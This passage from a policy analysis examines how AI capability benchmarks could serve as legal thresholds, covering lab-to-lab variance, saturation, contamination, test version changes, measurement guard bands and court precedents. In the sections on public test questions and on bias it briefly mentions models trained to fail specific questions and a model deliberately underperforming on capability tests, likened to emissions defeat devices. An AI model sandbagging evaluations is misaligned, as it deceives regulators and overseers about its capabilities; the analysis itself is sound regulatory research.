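A legislature that let only one laboratory's result count would avoid conflicting results but lose a way to catch that laboratory's errors. Singapore found its 6-point error only because two other institutes had tested the same model. Whether several laboratories can share the work depends on how much results vary between laboratories (s_L), which nobody has measured well for an agent test with a fixed protocol.

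Chemists who validate a new method usually want at least eight laboratories and five materials. A similar study for AI could give eight laboratories the same written protocol and five models near the proposed threshold. Each laboratory would independently run a 500-task test ten times per model. That is 200,000 attempts in total, which would cost $200,000 at a hypothetical $1 each.

If s_L were 1 point, and each laboratory averaged nine runs with an s_r of 1.5, a laboratory's chance of misclassifying a model would exceed 5% only for models within about 1.8 points of the threshold. Any licensed laboratory could then run the official test. With an s_L of 3 points, that distance would grow to 5 points, and more runs would hardly reduce it. In that case, the organisers should repeat the study with identical software in every laboratory. If the results converged, the law could prescribe the software.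 If they didn't, the remaining differences would probably come from how the laboratories run the models or treat doubtful solutions. It would then be safer to name one official laboratory and a separate referee until someone found the cause.

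## How long a legally binding test stays valid

AI tests go out of date, so laboratories can agree closely on a score and still be measuring the wrong thing. A test reaches saturation when the best models score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Repairing the tasks or replacing the testing software can also change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Statutes often stay in force for decades, but OpenAI gave up on one popular coding test 18 months after helping to publish it. Less than five months later, it also gave up on the replacement it had recommended.

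### When a test counts as saturated

Hobbhahn and colleagues define a test as saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, which is 100% for most tests. The regulator should then replace the test. The table shows how this definition applies to five of the six tests they propose.

| Test | Questions | Most errors a model can make in one run and be within a point of 100% | Hobbhahn and colleagues' view in 2025 |
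|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 120 | Possibly close to saturated, but probably not with simple prompts |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 1 | Clearly not saturated |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 13 | Apparently not saturated |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1 | Plausibly saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | 50 | 0 | None given |

The definition is very strict for short tests. If two of GPQA-diamond's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98.99%, just outside the one-point band, and the test would never count as saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect that some of its questions have wrong answers or none, and would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for this. The regulator would then have to find out how many questions are faulty.

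Even with a large allowance for faulty tasks, SWE-bench Verified would not have counted as saturated in February 2026. The best score on the full 500 tasks was then 80.9%, about 18 points short of saturation. OpenAI had just found serious faults in at least 82 of the tasks. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score. That is still outside the one-point band, so a regulator who relied on the definition alone would have kept SWE-bench Verified just as OpenAI stopped using it.

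Saturation affects a fixed threshold less than a ranking. When the leading models all score 99%, the test can still show whether a weaker model is above 50%, but it cannot reliably rank the leading models. This is a problem for the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older test and keeping 500. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They were more worried about contamination, because the tasks come from 12 public software projects, half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and AI developers routinely train on public code.

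In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* showed that both problems were serious. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the checks required a detail that the task description never mentioned. One set of checks looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the whole test, well above Brand and Denain's estimate, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

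To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the clearest cases for such leaks.

Contamination distorts scores more when tasks are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting that the description left out, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later release of the software. A model that had never seen the project would probably have failed. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, which could put a model over a legal threshold, but OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination raises scores overall.

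Not all organisations followed OpenAI. Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" but still publishes results for it, while the SWE-bench team presents it as a set for "reliable evaluation". Hobbhahn and colleagues want official tests to be generally accepted. For this test, a regulator would have had to decide whose acceptance counts.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. A human-supervised automated review found 200, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Some checks rejected correct repairs and others accepted incomplete ones, so lowering the maximum score would not correct the results. According to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), OpenAI withdrew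 its recommendation on 8 July, 135 days after making it.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, because it expresses ability as a length of task. METR first finds out how long each task takes a human expert, by timing people or by asking for an estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human working time, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%.

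A time horizon can grow without limit, but METR needs hard tasks to measure it. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set of tasks it introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those. As models began to succeed at most of the tasks, the 95% intervals widened:

| Model | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
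|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 | 12.5 |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the test is nearly saturated. Aigazine reported that METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was even less certain, at 14.5 hours with an interval from 6 to 98. METR then corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated recent results by up to a quarter.

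When a model is near the limit of what a test can measure, small choices in the analysis can decide its legal status. When METR (2026) excluded the 15% of tasks that are public, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 7.2. Most of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. Under an eight-hour threshold, the model's status would depend on whether the law counted public tasks.

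The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that correcting for noise in them might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

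The range from 2 to 30 minutes is a poor place for a legislature to set a time-horizon threshold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people that long are almost equally hard for AI models, so a slightly better model can have a much longer horizon within that range. Difficulty rises more steadily for tasks of 30 minutes or more.

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next major update came more than six months later, on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports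 that the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new AI test. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Tasks that require judgement postpone saturation, but people have to grade them, which adds another source of disagreement.

A law with a two-hour threshold would have been much easier to apply, because METR has plenty of tasks of about that length. The EU's comparison with the leading models is harder to apply. Errors partly cancel when METR compares two models, but METR said in January that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the best one or 10% to 20% above it.

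### Public or secret questions

Hobbhahn and colleagues want an official test to be public if developers have to assess themselves, because developers need the questions to test their own models. They would forbid training on the questions and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch offenders. But developers can train on the questions by accident, because they collect training data from the internet, where copies of the questions spread. A public test also lets a dishonest developer teach its model to fail those particular questions.

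Under a fixed threshold, contamination mostly produces false positives, because it raises scores. A developer that removes test questions from its training data may avoid duties that fall on a careless competitor with an equally able model. Under a comparative rule like the EU's, contamination can also produce false negatives. If the leading models have memorised the answers and a smaller rival's model hasn't, that model will look further behind than it is.

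Secret questions avoid most of this, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could offer them through an online service. But OpenAI had to read SWE-bench Pro's tasks to show that the test was faulty. If a secret test had the same faults, a developer would receive a score but could not discover that 30% of the tasks were broken. It is also unclear whether a court would accept an unpublished standard. The questions also become less secret with use, because testing a closed model normally means sending them to its developer's servers.

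A compromise would be to write two sets of tasks following the same instructions, publish one for practice and keep the other secret for the official test. A developer could then estimate its official score, but only roughly. For the model in the opening example, with a true rate of 51%, the scores on two sets of 500 tasks would differ by up to 4.6 points in 95% of cases, even with unlimited runs. For the same reason, a gap of three points between a model's scores on the public and secret sets would be weak evidence of contamination. Testing other models on both sets would help, because a harder set is usually harder for all of them.

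After each testing period, the authority could publish the secret set and use it as the next practice set. Developers could then find faulty tasks and ask for a correction, although this would be months after the original result. Independent engineers should also review the secret tasks before they are first used, whereas OpenAI's reviewers checked SWE-bench Pro only after its faults had caused harm.

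### When version 2 changes a model's status

METR's change from version 1 to version 1.1 of its tests in January 2026 shows how an update can affect a threshold. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also replaced its testing software. Suppose that a law had set the threshold at 100 minutes:

| Model | Version 1 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | Below in both |
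| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | Moves above |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | Moves above |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | Above in both |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | Above in both |

Two models would have entered the regulated class even though nobody had changed them. METR notes that most of the new estimates are within the old margins of error, so the results do not contradict each other. But a developer that had already released its model would face the same legal consequences as if the results did contradict each other.

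Other testers have made similar changes. Epoch AI gave its SWE-bench Verified test a better scaffold and higher token limits in February 2026. Scores rose significantly, and Epoch's main graph now leaves out the older results. The SWE-bench team says that results from the first and second major releases of its own scaffold may not be comparable.

A legislature could respond in several ways:

- **Fixed reference.** The law names version 1 and keeps it until the legislature amends the law. Developers know what applies, but the authority has to go on using tasks that it knows to be faulty or leaked.
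- **Automatic update.** The newest version applies as soon as the testing body publishes it. Corrections take effect quickly, but a developer that complied on Monday may be in breach on Tuesday, and the testing body in effect decides who has duties.
- **Transition period.** The new version applies at once to new models and, say, six months later to models already on the market. Developers get time to comply, though a dangerous model may go unregulated in the meantime.

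The authority can reduce unexpected changes of status by testing the same models with both versions and converting the threshold. The five models above gained 23% on average (geometric mean), so 100 minutes in version 1 corresponds to about 123 minutes in version 1.1. With that threshold all five would have kept their status, although o3 would have been only two minutes below it. The authority should base the conversion on models near the threshold, because the change affected weak models very differently, with one version of GPT-4 losing 57%.

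The EU used both a transition period and a conversion when it replaced its laboratory test of cars' fuel consumption and emissions. The new, more realistic test applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to almost all new cars a year later. Until 2020, the EU converted the new test's carbon dioxide results to the old scale to judge whether manufacturers had met their targets.

Converting the threshold to a new version of the test makes sense when that version only replaces the questions, but would be a mistake when it corrects an error in the old one. Nobody should adjust a threshold to preserve a result like the one DeepSeek's R1 got when it ran out of tokens. The testing body should therefore publish its reasons for each change and say which results it now considers wrong. For models with those results, a short transition period would be fairer than either immediate duties or a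 permanent exemption.

### Updating every six months

Under the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, the threshold would normally rise as the leading models improved, and older models would drop out of the class. This fits the EU's definition, but a model does not become less dangerous when its competitors improve. A law aimed at a particular danger should update the questions every six months but keep the required level of ability fixed.

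Six months is a long time between updates to a test of the leading models. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about 2.6-fold every six months. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted less than six months, and only 99 days after introducing version 1.1, METR warned about horizons above 16 hours. An authority would need the power to suspend a faulty test between scheduled updates, and the law would have to state what applies during the suspension. The law could, for instance, keep existing classifications in place and rely on training compute for new models.

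Six months is very short for EU law-making, however. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, a delegated act on the thresholds or benchmarks takes effect only after the European Parliament and the Council have had three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If every update needed a delegated act, at least half of each six-month cycle would pass before the new test applied. The Commission would do better to set the required ability, the permitted error and the conversion method in the delegated act, and let a testing body replace questions within those limits.

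Developers also need to know which version of the test will apply to a model that takes longer than six months to train and test. The law could let them use the version in force when official testing begins, if they release the model within a fixed time. Without this rule, a developer could complete its tests in June and have to repeat them under a new version in July.

### A trial before the law depends on it

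Whether legal tests can keep pace depends on how long each test stays usable and how long its replacement takes to build. An authority could measure both over two years, before any duty depended on the results. Every six months, it would write a new secret set of 500 tasks, have engineers audit it, and test the same ten models on the old and new sets. It would then publish the old set and check whether models trained afterwards did better on it than on the secret one.

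The legislature should define success beforehand. It might require that switching versions, after scores are converted, moves no more than one in 20 models across the threshold, and that each task set lasts at least a year without saturation or clear signs of contamination. If the authority could also finish every new set within six months, the law could rely on the test. If sets became unusable faster than the authority could replace them, as happened at the top of METR's range in 2026, the test would be invalid for part of every year. The legislature would then need a second trigger for those periods, or a lower threshold at which good tasks are easier to find.

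## Who bears the doubt when a score falls near the threshold

Even on a sound, up-to-date test, some models will score so close to the threshold that nobody can tell which side they are on. The law still has to determine whether the duties apply to them. Legal metrology, the part of measurement science that deals with legal limits, has a general method for this. Police forces, sports bodies and vehicle regulators use versions of it.

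The main international guide is JCGM 106, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It distinguishes the legal limit, which applies to the true value of the quantity being measured, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a legal limit, and the reading at which the police write a ticket is an acceptance limit. The distance between the two is the guard band. A decision rule sets how wide the guard band is and which side of the legal limit it lies on. The guide leaves the choice of rule to policy-makers, so a legislature can use metrology to predict what each rule would do, but not to decide which to adopt.

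### From a score to a guard band

Suppose that a model scores y on a test with standard uncertainty u, and that the threshold is T. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the tester knew little about the model beforehand, the probability that its true score is above the threshold is

P = Φ((y − T)/u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The probability of conformity, meaning that the model is really below the threshold, is 1 − P. A model that scores exactly T has a P of 50%.

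Since 95% of a normal distribution lies below 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, P reaches 95% when (y − T)/u = 1.645. An authority that wants to be 95% sure that a model exceeds the threshold therefore needs

y ≥ T + 1.645u

and a firm that wants to be 95% sure that its model is below the threshold needs y ≤ T − 1.645u. The factor is smaller than the 1.96 in a two-sided 95% interval because only errors in one direction matter.

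With a threshold of 50% and a u of 1.5 points, the guard band is 2.5 points wide. The last four columns of the table show how often a single run would place a model in the regulated class, depending on its true score.

| Who bears the doubt | Duty begins at a score of about | True score 47% | 49% | 51% | 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority, which must prove excess | 52.5% | Under 0.1% | 1% | 16% | 64% |
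| Both sides, with no margin | 50% | 2% | 25% | 75% | 98% |
| The firm, which must prove absence | 47.5% | 36% | 84% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Metrologists call the chance of wrongly rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the chance of wrongly accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. When a capability test triggers legal duties, the producer's risk is the chance of a false positive, and the consumer's risk is the chance of a false negative. Unless the test itself changes, a legislature can reduce one risk only by increasing the other.

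A guard band moves the borderline but does not remove it. If the authority must prove that a model exceeds the threshold, and the guard band therefore puts the cutoff at 52.5%, a model with a true score of 52.5% will test above and below that cutoff equally often.

Raman and colleagues' precautionary check compares the upper end of a confidence interval with the threshold, so the firm bears the doubt. With a two-sided 95% interval, the duty would begin at 47.1%. Levy and Perl's certificates work the same way, since a system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is acceptable.

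### Making the band narrower

Averaging five runs reduces the standard uncertainty u from 1.5 to 0.67 points and the guard band from 2.5 to 1.1 points. The duty then begins at a score of 51.1% if the authority bears the doubt and 48.9% if the firm does. If scores were spread evenly over a 40-point range around the threshold, the share of models whose status depends on who bears the doubt would fall from 12% to 6%.

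That calculation counts only the variation between runs in one laboratory. *Beyond Phytosterol Profiling in Greek Olive Oil*, a 2026 study of oils whose natural composition is close to a legal limit, bases the uncertain band on how much results differ between laboratories. That approach is the better model for a law that lets several laboratories test. If laboratories' long-run averages had a standard deviation of 1 point, the guard band for five runs would be 2.0 points instead of 1.1.

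A rule without a margin must also account for uncertainty. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, explains why simple acceptance criteria alone cannot define a valid decision rule. The usual remedy is to cap the uncertainty. In one rule for checking measuring instruments, OIML requires twice the standard uncertainty to be at most a third of the largest permitted error. A legislature could likewise keep the line at exactly 50% but accept only results with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points or less. That would take nine runs if a single run had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

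### How many models each rule misjudges

The overall number of mistakes also depends on how many products are close to the limit. OIML gives the example of a factory where 90 of every 100 resistors meet the specification. The factory tests them all and uses a narrow guard band to keep bad ones from reaching customers. It ships 84, including one bad one, and rejects 16, including seven good ones.

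Unlike resistors, developers might respond to the decision rule. If the duty begins at a measured score of 52.5%, a developer has a reason to stop improving its model at 52%. A model with a true score of 52% is above the legal threshold but would escape the duty in 62% of single runs. An authority that estimated the number of mistakes from today's models could therefore underestimate the number for future models.

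A legislature can also offset a guard band by moving the threshold. If u stays at 1.5 points, the duty begins at 47.5% both under a 50% threshold where the developer bears the doubt and under a 45.1% threshold where the authority bears it. The rules stop being equivalent when testing improves. With five runs, the starting point rises to 48.9% under the first rule, which helps the developer, but falls to 46.2% under the second, which hurts it.

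A developer that runs its own tests therefore shouldn't benefit from their uncertainty. If the authority had to prove that a model exceeded the threshold and calculated the margin from the developer's results, a test with a standard uncertainty (u) of 5 points would raise the score at which the duty begins to 58.2%. The law could prevent this by setting a maximum uncertainty and basing a fixed guard band on it, so that a careless test would not widen the margin.

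### Caps on capability growth

A cap on growth, such as the limits that the SAFE AI Act draft would allow, compares two scores. If their errors are independent and each has a standard uncertainty of u, the uncertainty of the difference is

√(u² + u²) = √2 × u

If each score has a standard uncertainty (u) of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard uncertainty of 2.1 points, and the guard band is 3.5 points. Suppose the law allows a rise of five points every six months. The authority could prove a violation only if it measured a rise of at least 8.5 points, while a firm could prove compliance only if the measured rise was 1.5 points or less. Averaging five runs of each model would change those figures to 6.6 and 3.4 points.

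If the law gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, the total allowance depends on the choice of baseline. Comparing each model with the one before it gives the developer a new 3.5-point allowance every time, or 14 points over four periods. Comparing every model with the same early baseline gives the developer only one 3.5-point allowance on the total rise of 20 points. The authority should measure that baseline with many runs, since an error in it would affect every later comparison.

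The problem is worse for measures with wide confidence intervals. If the errors in METR's time horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are typical and independent, an authority would have to measure almost a fivefold increase before it could be 95% sure that a model's time horizon had more than doubled. The actual increase needed would be lower, because some of the errors cancel.

### Four fields that already use margins

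| Field | Legal limit | Authority normally acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (OIML's worked example) | 100 km/h | 107 km/h or more |
| Breath alcohol in England and Wales | 35 micrograms per 100 ml | 40 or more |
| Salbutamol, an asthma drug, in athletes' urine | 1.0 micrograms per ml | More than 1.2 |
| Nitrogen oxides from new types of diesel car on the road, from September 2023 | 80 mg/km | More than 88 mg/km |

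In all four, the person or firm under suspicion gets the benefit of the doubt, though for somewhat different reasons.

The speed example uses a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. A ticket may end in court, so the police want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding, which requires a reading of about 107 km/h. At 95% confidence, 103.4 km/h would be enough, so the confidence level matters as much as the radar's accuracy. The example is only an illustration, but German police apply a simpler version, usually subtracting 3 km/h from readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones. Letting a driver off at 103 km/h does little harm, and a government that thinks the margin too generous can lower the speed limit.

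Breath tests can lead to a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Police in England and Wales take two readings and use the lower one, and they normally don't prosecute below 40 micrograms. In Washington State, King County District Court's *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* (2010) excluded two drivers' results because the state had not supplied a measurement of their uncertainty. A panel of the court's judges required one for every breath test used as evidence.

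A higher county court reversed that ruling. In *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division* (Appelwick, 2013), the Court of Appeals accepted that every breath result has a margin of uncertainty but upheld the reversal. Prosecutors in Washington therefore don't have to provide a confidence interval before a court can admit a breath result. The first ruling still suggests a modest rule for AI, that a tester should have to report a score's uncertainty no matter who bears the doubt.

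Anti-doping rules are closest to the formula above. Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien (2023), in *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances*, explain that the World Anti-Doping Agency sets a decision limit by adding a guard band to the threshold. A laboratory reports a violation only above that limit, when it can be at least 95% sure that the sample exceeds the threshold. Athletes are normally liable for a banned substance in their bodies even if they didn't intend to take it. Some of these substances are ordinary medicines that athletes may use in limited amounts, so a false accusation would be particularly unfair.

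WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas* (2020), the Latvian edition of its technical document on decision limits, shows how the agency calculates them. For salbutamol, the threshold is 1.0 micrograms per ml, and WADA permits an uncertainty there of at most 10%, or 0.1 micrograms per ml. It multiplies that uncertainty by 1.645 and adds the threshold to get 1.16, which it rounds up to 1.2. The laboratory uses the average of three measurements, and its own uncertainty must not exceed the maximum. A more precise laboratory must still use the same limit, so athletes know it before the test.

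If a result is between the threshold and the decision limit, the laboratory reports it as negative but recommends that the anti-doping authority consider it when planning future tests. An AI authority could similarly order more test runs for a model that scored 51%, without imposing the full duties.

The emissions rule began with a much wider margin. The EU measures nitrogen oxides on the road with portable equipment, which is less accurate than laboratory equipment. It multiplies the legal limit by a "conformity factor" to set the highest passing result. The factor was 2.1 for new types of car from September 2017, 1.43 from January 2020 and 1.10 from September 2023. With a limit of 80 mg/km, the highest passing results were 168, 114 and 88 mg/km.

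The EU gave manufacturers the benefit of the doubt partly because a failed test could keep a whole type of car off the market. The first factor, which let cars exceed the emissions limit by 110%, also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. When the EU adopted it, only 50 of those 110 percentage points were for measurement error. Three cities challenged the factor in court. An AI law should state any transitional allowance separately from the margin for error, so that people can see how much of the leniency is for measurement error.

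### Who is making the claim

In all four fields, an authority accuses someone of exceeding a limit and has to allow for measurement error. When a manufacturer claims that its product meets a specification, metrologists often require the manufacturer to allow for the error instead. Under ISO 14253-1, the default rule for proving conformity moves each acceptance limit inwards by 2u, so a product that passes has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the specification.

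A capability trigger can involve either kind of claim. If an authority wants to fine a developer for releasing an unregistered model, it is making an accusation, and the speed and breath-test examples support giving the developer the benefit of the doubt. If a developer wants to release a powerful model without the extra duties, it is claiming that the model is below the threshold. That makes it more like the manufacturer, so it can reasonably bear the doubt. The argument for a rule-out standard also supports this, since a model's failure on a test doesn't prove that it lacks the capability.

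One law could use both rules. Suppose a developer's own careful test gave 47%, the developer released the model without the extra duties, and the authority later measured 51%. The duties could apply from then on, because the developer can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. But the authority could not fine the developer for the earlier release, because a score of 51% does not prove that the model is above the threshold. The developer would therefore know that it would not be penalized for an honest mistake near the threshold.

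### Where the comparison with metrology breaks down

OIML's method applies to a single quantity that is defined well enough to have essentially one true value. A car's speed at a given moment meets that condition, but "high-impact capabilities", the quantity to be measured under EU law, does not, because a model's score changes with the scaffold and token budget. A law can solve this by defining the quantity as the score under one complete protocol, but the guard band then protects only against errors in that score, not against errors in judging how dangerous the model is.

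Metrologists can also check a measurement against a reference of known value, but AI testers have no model with a certified true ability. If two laboratories test the same open-weight model with the same faulty protocol, they will agree on the wrong score.

The most serious difference concerns bias. The guide assumes that the tester has corrected all known significant systematic errors before calculating a guard band. In AI testing, these errors can be far larger than the random ones. For example, the model that scored 44% with a standard scaffold and 56% with a later one would be exempt on its first score, even under the rule that makes the firm bear the doubt.

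An authority could widen the margin if it knew how much testers usually miss. Suppose that better elicitation typically adds 4 points, with a standard uncertainty of 3 points. A firm would then have to score no more than

50 − 4 − 1.645 × √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 40.5%

to be 95% sure that its model was below the threshold. That is a much heavier burden than 47.5%, and extra runs would hardly reduce it. If the authority had to prove excess instead, the duty would begin at 51.5%, because the correction for missed ability works in its favour. These figures are only as good as the estimate of what testers miss, and nobody has a reliable estimate for dangerous tasks.

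A guard band allows for instrument error, but it doesn't help if the tested object behaves differently during the test. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Road testing was a better remedy for that than any guard band. A model that deliberately performs badly in a capability test poses the same problem.

The measured quantity can also be a poor proxy for what the law regulates. Anti-doping rules limit the dose of salbutamol, but the test measures its concentration in urine. The cyclist Chris Froome had a concentration of 1,428 nanograms per ml, well above the decision limit of 1,200, but WADA (2018) explained that he was able to show how a permitted dose could have produced it. A benchmark is a similarly indirect measure of danger, so a developer whose model scores above the threshold may need a way to show that the score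 is misleading.

Many substances banned in sport have no numerical limit, so any amount that a laboratory can reliably detect may count as a violation. *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* objects that some laboratories can detect smaller amounts than others, so an athlete's result may depend on which one tests the sample. A law that covered a model whenever any tester demonstrated an ability would have the same defect, though it would miss fewer dangerous models.

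### Choosing where the doubt should fall

For random error, the choice of rule depends mainly on the relative cost of the two mistakes. Let r be the cost of missing a model above the threshold divided by the cost of regulating one below it. Regulation has the lower expected cost when

P > 1/(1 + r)

If missing a model that should be regulated is as bad as regulating one that should not be, the duty should begin at a score of 50%. If missing a model is three times as bad, the duty should begin at 49.0%, and if it is 19 times as bad, at 47.5%. Raising the ratio from 19 to 99 lowers the starting score by only one more point, to 46.5%. If wrongly regulating a model is 19 times as bad as missing one, the duty should begin at 52.5%.

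For small random errors, r is probably close to 1, because models just above and just below the threshold are about equally dangerous. A legislature could use no margin, or a small one that counts against the firm, and pay for enough test runs that the choice matters little. Large errors from poor elicitation need a separate allowance or better testing.

The threshold may matter more than either. In 2013 WADA raised its limit for a breakdown product of cannabis from 15 to 150 nanograms per ml, to catch fewer athletes who might have used the drug outside competition. According to WADA, the decision limit is now 180, so the guard band is 30 nanograms per ml, much smaller than the 135 by which the threshold rose.

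An authority could learn how large the allowance for elicitation should be by retesting models it has exempted. OIML notes that showing an accepted product is bad takes a second measurement with much less uncertainty than the first. For AI, the closest equivalent would be several months of work by a strong independent team, with many runs and freedom to change the scaffold. The team could retest every exempted model that scored within, say, 15 points of the threshold. If almost none crossed the threshold, the 47.5% line would be cautious enough. If many did, the authority would have to lower the line or require that level of testing before granting an exemption.

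## What courts require of duties that depend on a measurement

Even when a guard band makes clear which score triggers a duty, a developer can still challenge the duty's lawfulness in court. Courts have had few chances to rule on capability triggers. The closest precedents concern noise near a school, seat belts, vacuum cleaners, cigarettes, car exhausts and visitors to a shopping website. They suggest that judges will tolerate considerable measurement error. Judges have been stricter about who chose the test, whether the people bound by it could find out what the test was, and whether an authority punished a firm for something the firm could not have known.

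### Vagueness and fair notice in the United States

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a city ordinance against noise that disturbed classes. A man convicted after a demonstration outside a high school had argued that the ordinance was too vague, but the Court noted that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from language. The ordinance set no decibel limit and did not need one, because a court could judge a noise by its effect on the school. A capability trigger without a numerical threshold might survive a vagueness challenge for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because most people can tell when noise is disrupting a lesson, while specialists disagree about which AI models are highly capable.

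In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court set a looser vagueness standard for economic regulation, because businesses plan what they do, can read the rules beforehand, and can often ask the authority what a rule means. The Court also allows more vagueness when penalties are civil, and less when a law threatens free speech. The case concerned an Illinois village that required a licence to sell items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs. A shop sued before the village had enforced the rule, and the Court sided with the village.

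A firm that challenges an economic rule for vagueness before it is enforced has to show that the rule is vague in all its applications. Few developers could show this for a capability trigger, because the strongest model in the world surely counts as "high-impact" under any reading of the term. A developer with a borderline model would do better to wait and contest its own classification. It could also argue that publishing a model's weights is a form of speech, which would bring back the stricter vagueness standard for laws that restrict speech.

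Run-to-run variance is a different problem from vagueness. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact makes conduct illegal, not when that fact is hard to prove. A statute that covers models whose long-run average score under a named protocol exceeds 50% defines the fact clearly, even though a single run may put a model on the wrong side of that threshold. By contrast, a firm would not know what to measure, however many experiments it ran, if the statute covered models with "dangerous cyber capabilities" and named no test.

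Even a precise rule can be unfair if it is applied to earlier conduct. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the broadcasting regulator had decided in 2004 that a single swear word or a brief shot of nudity could be indecent, and had applied this view to programmes shown before then. The Supreme Court set the decisions aside. This included the decision against Fox, which had not been fined, because the finding could harm its reputation and count against it later. A developer could make a similar argument if its model crossed a threshold only because the testing body changed versions of its test. For example, under a 100-minute threshold, METR's revision of its tests would have moved Claude Opus 4 into the regulated class. An authority could impose duties from then on, but it could hardly penalise Anthropic for the months before the revision.

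In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court cancelled a $25,000 fine that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had imposed on General Electric for distilling a contaminated solvent to reuse it. The court accepted the EPA's reading that its disposal rules forbade this step. It cancelled the fine because a firm that studied the rules and the agency's public statements in good faith could not have identified the requirement with "ascertainable certainty", and the EPA's own offices had disagreed about it.

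The same court applied that principle to a test in *United States v. Chrysler* (1998). To check seat-belt anchorages, testers pulled on the belts through a block shaped like a human pelvis, but the safety standard did not specify where on the seat to place the block. Chrysler's cars passed with the block in one position and failed in the position the government used. The court rejected the recall the government sought because Chrysler had no fair notice of which position was required.

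The same problem arises in an AI test if the law does not specify the scaffold. Suppose a law set a 50% threshold without naming one. OpenAI would have a strong defence against a penalty over GPT-5.4 mini, because the Center for AI Safety compared two scaffolds and the model scored above 50% with one and below 50% with the other.

### The hearing owed before a loss

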